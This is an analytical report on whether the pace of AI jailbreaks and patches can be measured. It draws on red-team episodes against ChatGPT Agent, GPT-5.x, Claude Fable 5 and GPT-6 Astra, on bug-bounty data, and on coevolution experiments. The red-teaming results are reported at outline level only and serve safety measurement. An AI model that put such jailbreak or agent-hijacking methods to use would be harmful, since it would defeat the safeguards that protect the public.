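OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found the flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

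These were software flaws rather than jailbreaks, since the attacker wasn't trying to get forbidden help from the model. A programmer can often fix a software flaw in one place, but patching a jailbreak may require retraining a classifier without making it block too many harmless requests. So one business day is probably quick for a jailbreak patch.

OpenAI's work with the UK Institute on biological misuse went more slowly. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week, and the Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its product or policy enforcement, or by retraining its classifiers. The Institute submitted about one report a week, but this rate doesn't show how fast the cycle runs in a deployed model, because several reports could be open at once and the Institute was testing prototypes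 with OpenAI's account-banning system switched off.

By the end of this period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while developing an attack. The Institute thought a real attacker doing the same would probably be noticed and eventually banned. Hours of effort don't measure this difficulty, because someone who has to keep replacing banned accounts may need weeks for work that a tester can do in a day.

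The date of a patch is less informative if nobody has checked that the patch works. After the Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the testers had a configuration problem, so they could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI reports, however, that the final safeguards blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks that outside experts had found in separate tests.

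OpenAI measured the effect of a patch more directly for GPT-5.6. It searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips or their equivalent. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the initial safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further patches it solved none.

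Four private testing organisations also had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, and OpenAI patched everything they found before the launch on July 9, so each patch took at most 36 days. By launch, OpenAI had also reproduced the Institute's jailbreaks and worked to patch them, but the Institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Whether a similar jailbreak would complete a cycle depends on whether one counts jailbreaks by wording or by mechanism.

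A company can patch a separate classifier while a model is in service, but larger changes to what the model itself refuses often come with the next release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that each model refused without its surrounding safeguards.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
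|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |

OpenAI used prompts designed to break its earlier models, which partly explains those models' low scores. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra's improvement probably extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks and worse on biology. But OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards around GPT-5.6, adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Tracking only the model's own refusals would miss that improvement, but most of what changed with Astra would not show up in the classifiers.

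OpenAI's searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The company added patches and continued to test them. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI counted about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra. That figure is incomplete, and the company says its search methods had become more efficient, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less for Astra than for GPT-5.6.

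### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The case with the clearest dates is from June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That day it also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

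SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. The government was concerned about a different finding, in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script to see when his access would end and recorded the cut-off at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time that day.

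Anthropic described the finding as a potential jailbreak that was narrow, not universal. Its later tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access to routine defensive work in a borderline area that the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

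Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, working with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed that the controls were lifted, according to Fortune (2026).

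These dates put limits on how long discovery and patching took. The government learned of the jailbreak within three days of the model's release. Anthropic does not say when Amazon found it, and Amazon could have found it earlier if it had access before launch. The patched model was back in service 19 days after the controls took effect. The classifier may have been ready sooner, because Anthropic had to wait for the government to lift the controls.

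No date is available for the next jailbreak. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in tests a month later. Neither finding rules out another narrow jailbreak like Amazon's. The suspension also interrupted the cycle. Normally, people continue to use and attack a model while its developer works on a patch, but ordinary users could not look for new jailbreaks while this one was offline.

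### Can these figures give a cycle speed?

| Date | System | Category | Effort to find a jailbreak | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes, with a public attack | No date published |
| Six months later | Another unnamed system | Biology | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | No date published |
| May–August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, including prototypes | Biology | Over a dozen reports of weaknesses | Fixes during roughly weekly meetings |
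| Summer 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Agent hijacking, not a jailbreak | Not given | Within one business day |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Several updates, final version not verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks, narrow jailbreak | Not given, but reported within 3 days of release | In service 19 days after the controls |
| Before July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, with inside access | Mitigations for reported jailbreaks by launch |
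| July 29, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Weapons and cyberattacks | $58 | No date published |
| July 29, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons and cyberattacks | Under $300 | No date published |
| July 29, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Weapons and cyberattacks | None found; estimated at over $14,000 | None needed for these tests |
| Before September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Automated search, partly counted at 200,000 GPU-hours | Mitigations added, testing continued |

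These figures can't be used to compute a cycle speed, because they cover different systems, categories and attackers, and no row gives the dates of two successive jailbreaks with a patch between them. Even the direction of change is unclear, because the jailbreak that took the least effort worked on a model tested in July 2026, long after the Institute had needed seven hours to jailbreak a better-defended model.

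The Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 come closest to a series, because the same testers repeatedly broke one system in one category as OpenAI patched it. A date for each round would show how fast that exercise went, but that speed would still depend on how often the two teams arranged to test and on access that outside attackers don't have.

Hours of effort cannot replace the missing dates, as a rough calculation (not a published result) shows. Suppose a patch takes 19 days, as with Fable 5, and one expert starts looking for the next jailbreak as soon as the patch is in place. If the search takes 10 minutes, the cycle lasts about 19 days. If it takes seven hours, or one working day, the cycle lasts about 20 days. Effort increases 40-fold, but the cycle is only about 5% longer.

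If the developer can patch within one day, the same increase in effort roughly doubles the cycle, from one day to two. Seven hours of effort could therefore mean a cycle of anywhere from two days to nearly three weeks, depending on the patch time. The cycle would be even longer if nobody started looking immediately, or if the patch had to wait for a new model.

New models also limit how long a series can run on one system. GPT-6 Astra arrived eight weeks after GPT-5.6, which left time for only two full 20-day cycles before many attackers would have moved to the newer model. A longer series would have to follow successive models and distinguish patches made while a model was in service from changes that came with its successor.

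The definition of a jailbreak can change during the same period. Anthropic has published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools receives a 0, whatever its other scores.

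Amazon's finding might well rate 0 on this scale, since other available models could do the same work. A count of serious jailbreaks would then exclude the best-dated episode. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability from 2021. This jailbreak would have been serious before other tools could detect the flaw, but it rates 0 today. A count of serious jailbreaks could therefore fall as ordinary tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

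Developers also change what their safeguards are meant to block. In September 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, let people look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some requests that needed a jailbreak in June may therefore have been allowed by September.

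## How much of the measured speed comes from who attacks and who counts?

People find jailbreaks sooner when more of them are looking, so even a complete set of dates would not show how strong a safeguard is. The measured speed also depends on what the people counting decide to record, how often they check, and which jailbreaks they treat as the same. Either effect can hide a tenfold improvement in a safeguard.

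### The number of attackers

A simple estimate of the rate multiplies three quantities:

jailbreaks found per week = attackers × hours each attacker spends per week × chance of success per hour

The numbers in this example are invented. Each attacker spends five hours a week.

| Attackers | Total hours per week | Hours needed per jailbreak | Average time between jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7 weeks |
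| 2,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 5 days |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 7 weeks |

The second row has the same safeguard as the first but ten times as many attackers. In the third row, the developer has also made the safeguard ten times harder to break, which brings the average back to seven weeks. Someone who knew only the dates would see the same pace in the first and third rows and might conclude that the developer had made no progress.

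Biologists face the same problem with mutation supply, which is usually the main influence on cycle speed in the gene-for-gene simulations. They can't tell from a count of new mutants whether the population's size or its mutation rate has changed.

A full cycle also includes the time needed for a patch. If the patch takes 19 days, as with Claude Fable 5, and nobody searches for a new jailbreak until it is in place, the cycle lasts about 68 days with 200 attackers and 24 days with 2,000, so ten times as many attackers make it less than three times as fast. In practice, people keep searching while the developer works, and a large enough crowd will often find the next jailbreak before the last one stops working. As the number of attackers grows, the main limit on cycle speed therefore shifts from how fast they find jailbreaks to how fast the developer patches them.

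Chance also affects the measured speed. If jailbreaks turn up at random, once every seven weeks on average, a half-year will contain from one to eight of them about 96% of the time. Two jailbreaks in one half-year and six in the next would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

### Who the attackers are

The number of hobbyists, prize-seekers and criminals attacking a model can change quickly. In the week of Anthropic's public demonstration, participants did roughly as much work as one person working full-time for two years. A rate of jailbreak discovery measured that week would mostly reflect the publicity and prize money.

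The best evidence on how such crowds behave comes from software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public reward programmes on the HackerOne platform. The number of flaws found rose with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers typically turned up about 12.6 times as many flaws, compared with the ten times that the simple formula predicts. However, this compares different programmes, and those that attracted more people may also have had more flaws to find.

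Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an older theory that each person's skills and habits lead them to find some flaws and miss others. If jailbreaking works the same way, 20 people working 50 hours a week would probably run out of ideas sooner than 200 people working five, even though the total hours are the same.

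Reports also became less frequent as a programme aged, falling roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 27% as many reports in its 26th week as in its first. This may be partly because the easy flaws are gone, but researchers also leave. As a researcher found more flaws in a programme, the chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose, so the expected payoff at the tenth find was about 35% of that at the first. Moving to a newer programme paid better. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing programme in the month it opened.

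AI companies release new models every few months, and attackers may likewise move on to the newest ones. A fall in new jailbreaks for an older model could then mean that it has become safer or that people have lost interest in it. In the HackerOne data, reports to some programmes didn't decline in the usual way. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its programme launched. Maillart and colleagues list marketing and media attention among the possible reasons.

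### When AI joins the search

Automated search makes a count of attackers less useful, because one person can run many searches at once. Software security went through this change in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November, more than 100,000 new flaws had been recorded that year, more than double the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

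Counts of software vulnerabilities doubled in a year, but software probably did not become twice as flawed. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. A new tool for finding jailbreaks could similarly produce a burst of discoveries that is weak evidence about recent changes to safeguards.

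Attackers use only a small share of the recorded flaws. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), that share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites VulnCheck's figure for 2026 as stable at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. Because the total is growing, the number of exploited flaws can rise even when the share is stable or falling. In the first half of 2026, recorded flaws rose 45% from the previous six months and newly exploited ones rose 10%.

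Even this share depends on how flaws are recorded. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which increases the number recorded but not the number exploited. The share could therefore fall without any change in what attackers do.

The counts of exploited flaws differ even more. VulnCheck listed 495 new ones in the first six months of 2026, while *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 in eight months. Google's monthly average was about 67% higher than in 2025, while Talos found a 37% rise over a year in additions to the US government's list. VulnCheck's own figures are hard to reconcile. Its count went from 495 at the end of June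 to 1,363 in mid-November, so either the monthly rate of exploitation more than doubled or the two figures cover different things.

These organisations at least share a numbering system for flaws. Jailbreaks don't seem to have one, so counts of them probably differ even more. The number of jailbreaks researchers find may also be a poor measure of how many people use them to do harm.

### Whether attackers share ideas

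The simple formula adds up the attackers' chances of finding a jailbreak as if each worked alone and found a different one. If many of them find the same jailbreak, extra attackers add fewer new ones, and a single patch stops many people.

Software researchers study this overlap by measuring how often different people find the same flaw. The research organisation RAND examined flaws that a private group had kept secret from the software's makers. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, report that these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average and that others discovered about 5.7% of them per year. They note that the choice of time interval can change the rate considerably. CyberScoop reports that the overlap was 40% after 14 years, the longest interval in the data. A constant 5.7% per year would have produced about 56%, so some flaws may be much easier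 to find than others.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) supports that explanation. In the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the chance of rediscovery differed significantly between types of flaw, and people rediscovered severe flaws more often. The security blogger hboeck objects that RAND could not have known its rediscovery rate without seeing every flaw others had found. This is a serious problem because secret finds would be missing from the data, so the true overlap could be much higher. Criminals who keep their jailbreaks secret would cause the same error.

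Discoveries also arrive in clusters when attackers share ideas. Cornelißen cites the security firm CrowdStrike's observation that 88% of attacks with published demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's publication. When someone posts a jailbreak, others can copy it and try variations, which raises everyone's chance of success for a while. Several related jailbreaks may then appear in one week and none for the next two months. A speed calculated from the busy week would be far too high.

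### What a fixed team controls for

Having the same experts attack every model avoids some of these problems. The size of the crowd no longer matters, the testers can record their hours, and they report everything they find to the same place. The 40-fold difference in effort that the UK AI Security Institute measured between two models is therefore more informative than a count of public posts.

But the team also gets better at attacking, as Davies says his own has. A team could measure this by attacking an old, unchanged system again whenever it tests a new one. Suppose the old system took 10 hours to break last year and takes 4 this year, and the new system takes 10. The team has become 2.5 times as fast, so the new system would have taken about 25 hours with last year's skill. The comparison works only if the testers find a new jailbreak for the old system instead of reusing one they remember.

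A small team can also run out of ideas, as individual researchers did on HackerOne. A safeguard may then look strong because it stops everything that team thinks of. Learning has the opposite effect, making safeguards look weaker over time, and we can't tell from the hours alone which effect is larger.

A fixed team also draws on other attackers' work. The 10 minutes needed for the first of the two models exclude the time other people had spent developing the public attack.

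### Missing and false reports

Suppose people find a jailbreak every seven weeks but report only one in five. The record will show one every 35 weeks on average. If a new reward programme leads them to report three in five, the average falls to about 12 weeks, and the cycle seems three times as fast.

A change in procedure can have the same effect. According to Cornelißen, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, changed its rules on October 26, 2026, because of a flood of reports, many from researchers using AI tools. The project now takes reports of low and medium severity only in public and keeps its private channel for serious flaws. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below that level. A count of private reports alone would have collapsed in late October for reasons unrelated to curl's security.

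Different sources also cover different jailbreaks. Davies says models look very easy to break on Twitter but may look hard to break in company papers. One reason is that companies put most of their effort into a few dangerous categories, while someone posting online may be content with any offensive answer.

Some reports are false. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff check published code that supposedly exploits a software flaw. Fake AI-written examples have become common for prominent flaws, and staff most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code. Jailbreak claims need the same checking, since a model may give a confident answer that is useless to an attacker.

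Even genuine reports vary in importance. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that the number of reports cannot measure the gain in security, because it does not reflect how likely others were to find the same flaws. A patch for a jailbreak that nobody else would have found counts as a completed cycle but makes little difference to other attackers.

The number of undiscovered jailbreaks can be estimated with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the equivalent for software, in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed, and a second team searches independently. The estimated total is the first team's count times the second's, divided by the number that both found. If one team finds 20 jailbreaks and another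 finds 25, with five in common, the estimate is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. Together they have found 40, so about 60 remain undiscovered.

If the teams have read the same posts, they may have 10 jailbreaks in common. The estimate then falls to 50, with only 15 left to find. If the teams specialise in different methods, they overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate is also distorted when some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

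The method works best when the target stays the same, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* questions its value for code that changes quickly. A developer could avoid this problem by giving both teams a frozen copy of the model and its safeguards. There may also be no meaningful total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that undiscovered software flaws are essentially unlimited in practice. The same is probably true of jailbreak wordings, since attackers can combine known techniques in many ways. Estimating the number of mechanisms is more plausible, but the estimate would cover only those that teams like these two could find.

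### Delays and bundled patches

Late reports make counts for recent months too low. Of the 495 software flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year before evidence of exploitation appeared. The firm warns that its figures for recent flaws will keep growing as late evidence arrives. If half of all jailbreaks become public within three months and the rest take a year, the count for the latest quarter will always be half the true number, and a steady rate will look like a recent slowdown.

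Developers also release several patches together. According to Hinton, Microsoft's monthly update covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. The pace of patching therefore rose about 14-fold if measured in flaws but stayed the same if measured in updates. Attackers had exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's, so neither count is much evidence of what attackers were doing.

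If an AI company fixes five jailbreaks in one update every eight weeks, counting updates gives one cycle every eight weeks, however fast people find jailbreaks. When most fixes come with new models, the measured speed mostly reflects the company's release schedule.

### How often someone checks

Infrequent checks can make a cycle look much slower than it is, an error called aliasing. Suppose two jailbreak methods alternate as the more common one in a four-week cycle, and someone records their shares every 13 weeks. Thirteen weeks is three cycles plus one week, so each check comes one week later in the cycle than the last. The recorded shares therefore repeat every four checks, which looks like a 52-week cycle.

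| Week of the check | Full cycles completed | Point in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Start |
| 13 | 3 | One week in |
| 26 | 6 | Two weeks in |
| 39 | 9 | Three weeks in |
| 52 | 13 | Start |

The record shows one smooth cycle in 52 weeks, 13 times slower than the real four-week cycle. Checks every 12 weeks would always fall at the same point in the cycle and show no change, and so would tests of new models released every eight weeks. Avoiding this error requires checking more than twice per cycle, which here means more often than every two weeks.

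Real jailbreak cycles are probably too irregular to create such a neat false pattern, but quarterly checks would still miss most of the changes because they can show at most one per quarter.

The number of attacks in each check also matters. If a method accounts for 1% of attacks and someone examines 100 attacks each quarter, the method will be missing from the sample 37% of the time. It may seem to die out and come back, as in trench warfare, even though its share never changed. If it accounts for 0.1% of attacks, it has a 67% chance of not appearing all year, and an observer might conclude that newer methods had replaced it, as in an arms race. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires a sample of about 3,000 attacks.

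In software, old methods do turn up after long absences. Of the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's list, 11% had been public for more than four years before anyone reported that attackers were using them.

### Which jailbreaks count as the same

How we label jailbreaks can change the pattern we see without changing the speed. In this invented record of each month's most common jailbreak, the letter stands for the mechanism and the number for the wording. Mechanisms A and B belong to one broad family, X, and C belongs to another, Y.

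| Label | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A1 | B1 | A2 | C1 | B2 | A3 | 5 |
| Mechanism | A | B | A | C | B | A | 5 |
| Family | X | X | X | Y | X | X | 2 |

If jailbreaks are classified by wording, every one is new and none returns, which looks like an arms race. If they are classified by mechanism, there are just as many changes, but A and B keep coming back, which looks like trench warfare. If they are classified by family, there are only two changes, and X dominates almost throughout. Fine labels therefore tend to make jailbreaks appear to replace one another, while coarse labels tend to make them appear to persist.

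The choice of label also affects what counts as a patch. A fix that blocks wording A1 but not A2 ends a cycle in the first row, but in the second row the jailbreak is still unpatched.

### The minimum data

Before anyone could interpret a cycle speed for jailbreaks, they would need at least:

- the dates of each jailbreak, its patch and the next jailbreak, for one system and one category of forbidden help
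- the hours or computing power that attackers spent, with separate figures for the public, paid testers and automated search, and a note of what access each had
- the date of every change to the safeguards and to the rules about what they should block
- an estimate of how many jailbreaks go unreported, from at least two groups that search independently
- a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, written before the counting starts and applied to both wordings and mechanisms
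- checks several times per expected cycle, with enough attacks in each to detect rare methods

A developer has some of this information, including its patch dates and traffic, but outsiders would need the developer to publish those records. Nobody has a full account of the time attackers spend. With a reasonable estimate of that time, researchers could report hours per jailbreak alongside jailbreaks per week, which would distinguish the first and third rows of the opening example.

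They would also need enough cycles. If jailbreaks arrive at random, an average based on 16 of them has a standard error of about 25%. At one every seven weeks, collecting 16 would take more than two years, and a newer model would probably replace the system long before then.

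## What tests separate the two patterns better than speed?

Biologists who have kept old hosts and parasites can test whether either side has become stronger without timing any cycles. In a time-shift test, they expose hosts from one time to parasites from another and see whether the parasites can infect them. This doesn't show whether an old variant had disappeared before it came back, which is the difference between an arms race and trench warfare. Further evidence comes from tables of which parasites infect which hosts, and from the age and diversity of the variants.

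### How a time-shift test works

Researchers save samples of a host and its parasite at regular intervals, usually by freezing them. Later they revive the samples and expose hosts from each date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. Most of this work uses bacteria and phages, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing.

In *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) predicted how well parasites would do against hosts from different times under each pattern. If both sides keep accumulating improvements, parasites should do better against hosts from further in the past and worse against hosts from further in the future. If the same variants repeatedly become common and then rare, the parasites' success should also rise and fall as the time between parasite and host grows.

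The two tables below apply this to jailbreaks, with invented numbers. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that succeed. The first shows escalation.

| Attacks from | January defences | April defences | July defences | October defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| April | 70 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| July | 85 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| October | 95 | 85 | 70 | 50 |

October's attacks nearly always beat January's defences, and its defences nearly always stop January's attacks. Yet all year, attacks succeed half the time against defences from the same month, so testing only current attacks on current defences would show no change.

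The second table shows fluctuation, with a cycle that lasts a year.

| Attacks from | January defences | April defences | July defences | October defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| April | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| July | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| October | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

Here October's attacks do well against July's defences and badly against January's. January's attacks do badly in April but work again by October.

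For gaps of up to three months, the two tables are identical, with attacks succeeding 70% of the time against the previous defences, 50% against the current ones and 30% against the next. Gandon and colleagues warn of this problem and conclude that only tests over fairly long periods can tell the patterns apart.

A chase, in which new variants replace old ones without either side getting stronger, would combine features of both tables. October's attacks would fail against January's defences, as in the second table, but January's attacks would also fail against October's defences, as in the first. Detecting escalation therefore requires testing new attacks on old defences, while detecting a return requires testing old attacks on new defences. This extension to chases is inferred from the definitions and is not one of Gandon and colleagues' predictions.

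They also give a formula for the fluctuating case, with two variants on each side:

average success = 1/2 + A₁A₂ · cos(C − BD) · [sin(BG/2)/(BG/2)]²

A₁ and A₂ are the sizes of the swings in host and parasite variants, B is 2π divided by the length of the cycle, and C is how far the parasite lags behind the host. D is the time gap being tested. G is the length of time each sample covers, since a sample often mixes individuals from several generations.

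By this formula, even large swings produce small differences in success. If each side's variants swing between 20% and 80% of the population, success varies only between 41% and 59%. The range narrows to between 46% and 54% when each sample covers half a cycle, and the variation disappears when each sample covers a whole cycle. A test at a gap of exactly one cycle would also miss any change, because it gives the same result as a test with no gap.

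### What the tests have found

The best-known results come from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage, which escalate in rich laboratory medium and cycle in soil. Early experiments covered only a short part of their coevolution. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed the pair for longer. They tested infection and sequenced a phage gene that helps determine which bacteria the phage can infect. Fluctuation was present throughout and became more important as escalation slowed.

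Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing drawbacks of further adaptation, but the useful mutations might also have run out. Dennehy considers this unlikely because some populations contained phages that could infect every host, or bacteria that could resist every phage, but these types didn't take over.

Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, ran the most thorough test of this pair. They kept six populations in rich medium and six in medium with a tenth of the nutrients, and moved each to fresh medium 12 times. They sampled 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each population at every second transfer, then tested all 14,400 possible pairings within each population. Phages did better against past bacteria than future ones in five of the six populations in rich medium, but in only two of the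 six low-nutrient populations. In three of the low-nutrient populations, the range of opponents each side could beat changed significantly but in no consistent direction.

The same two species can therefore follow different patterns depending on their resources. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a well-funded safeguard against biological misuse might escalate while a neglected safeguard in another area cycles. A test that pooled the two would not describe either one accurately.

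Lopez Pascua and colleagues tested individuals because population averages can hide specialisation. If half of the phages could infect only past bacteria and the other half only future ones, average infectivity would be the same against both, as if no phage had specialised. They grew the phages on the original strain of bacteria, so they would have missed any that could no longer infect it, though earlier work had found such phages to be rare.

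#### Evidence from mud and leaves

Hosts and parasites from earlier generations are hard to find outside the laboratory. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, found some in the mud of a Belgian pond, which held dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of its parasite, the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*. They cut two sediment cores into two-centimetre layers, each covering about two to four years. They then hatched the eggs and exposed the water fleas to parasites from the same layer and from the layers directly below and above it.

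Parasites from the same layer as the water fleas infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for older parasites and 57% for newer ones. They did better than older parasites in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than newer ones in 11. The statistical evidence is modest. The effect was clear in the core where the researchers tested three parasite samples per layer, but not in the one where they had a single sample. They attribute the unclear result to large differences between individual parasites.

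Under escalation, newer parasites should do best, but they didn't. Gandon and colleagues take this as support for fluctuation, in which the parasite follows its host closely, less than a quarter of a cycle behind. But the test covered only one layer in each direction, and a chase would produce the same peak. Only longer gaps could show whether old parasites ever regain their success. They did in Decaestecker and colleagues' simulations, but those assumed a model that produces cycles.

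The pond also held evidence of lasting change. Newer parasites produced steadily more spores and reduced the water fleas' fertility more, while over the same years their ability to infect seemed to fluctuate with no overall trend. A test of jailbreaks should likewise record separately how often an attack gets through and how much harm the answer could do.

Studies of horse chestnut leaves show why both halves of the table are needed. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a test of new attackers against old defenders, in which phages from the leaves infected bacteria from the recent past best and were less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier. That pattern points to fluctuation. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, tested old attackers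 against new defenders. They found that bacteria resisted past phages better than current ones, however much earlier in the season the phages came from, which looks more like escalation. Both results can be true in a chase, or in a cycle longer than one season.

Defenders can also lose their protection against old attackers. Gandon and colleagues cite a patient who caught hepatitis C in 1977. Antibodies in his blood from 1991 could neutralise the virus as it was in 1990, but not the original strain.

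#### When infection tests and genes disagree

Success in a time-shift test can fluctuate even if the genes behind it don't. The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do* describes a 2019 experiment in which Papkou and colleagues kept a roundworm and a harmful bacterium together for 23 worm generations. The worms did worst against bacteria from their own time and better against past and future ones, the pattern expected under fluctuation. But when Papkou and colleagues sequenced worms from weeks 1, 12 and 23, they found no gene variants that selection had favoured in the first half and opposed in the second. Several variants had spread in the first half, and selection then stopped acting on them.

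The bacteria's genes did match the infection tests. The number of copies of a small piece of DNA that carries a toxin gene rose in the first half and fell in the second. So the bacteria seem to have reversed an earlier change while the other side moved on to different genes. From the infection results alone, someone would probably have assumed that the same variants were coming and going on both sides.

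*The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* cites time-shift tests on water fleas, snails and a plant rust as evidence that fluctuation is more common than arms races in nature. It suggests that laboratory tests tend to produce arms races because they are short, start with no genetic variety and use rich food. But the number of natural cases is small, and few places preserve old hosts and parasites as well as pond mud does.

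### Tables of who infects whom

Researchers can build a table of infections without an archive. They collect many hosts and parasites, try every combination and look at the pattern of successful infections.

In a nested table, the narrowest parasite infects only the most susceptible host, the next infects that host and one more, and so on up to the broadest, which infects them all. In a modular table, hosts and parasites fall into groups, and each parasite mainly infects hosts in its own group. *A New Pipeline for Designing Phage Cocktails Based on Phage-Bacteria Infection Networks* associates nested tables with the gene-for-gene model and modular ones with the matching-allele model. It also concludes that one phage can kill every bacterium in a perfectly nested table, while a modular table requires a phage for each group. The equivalent question for jailbreaks is whether one attack works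 on every company's model or each model needs its own.

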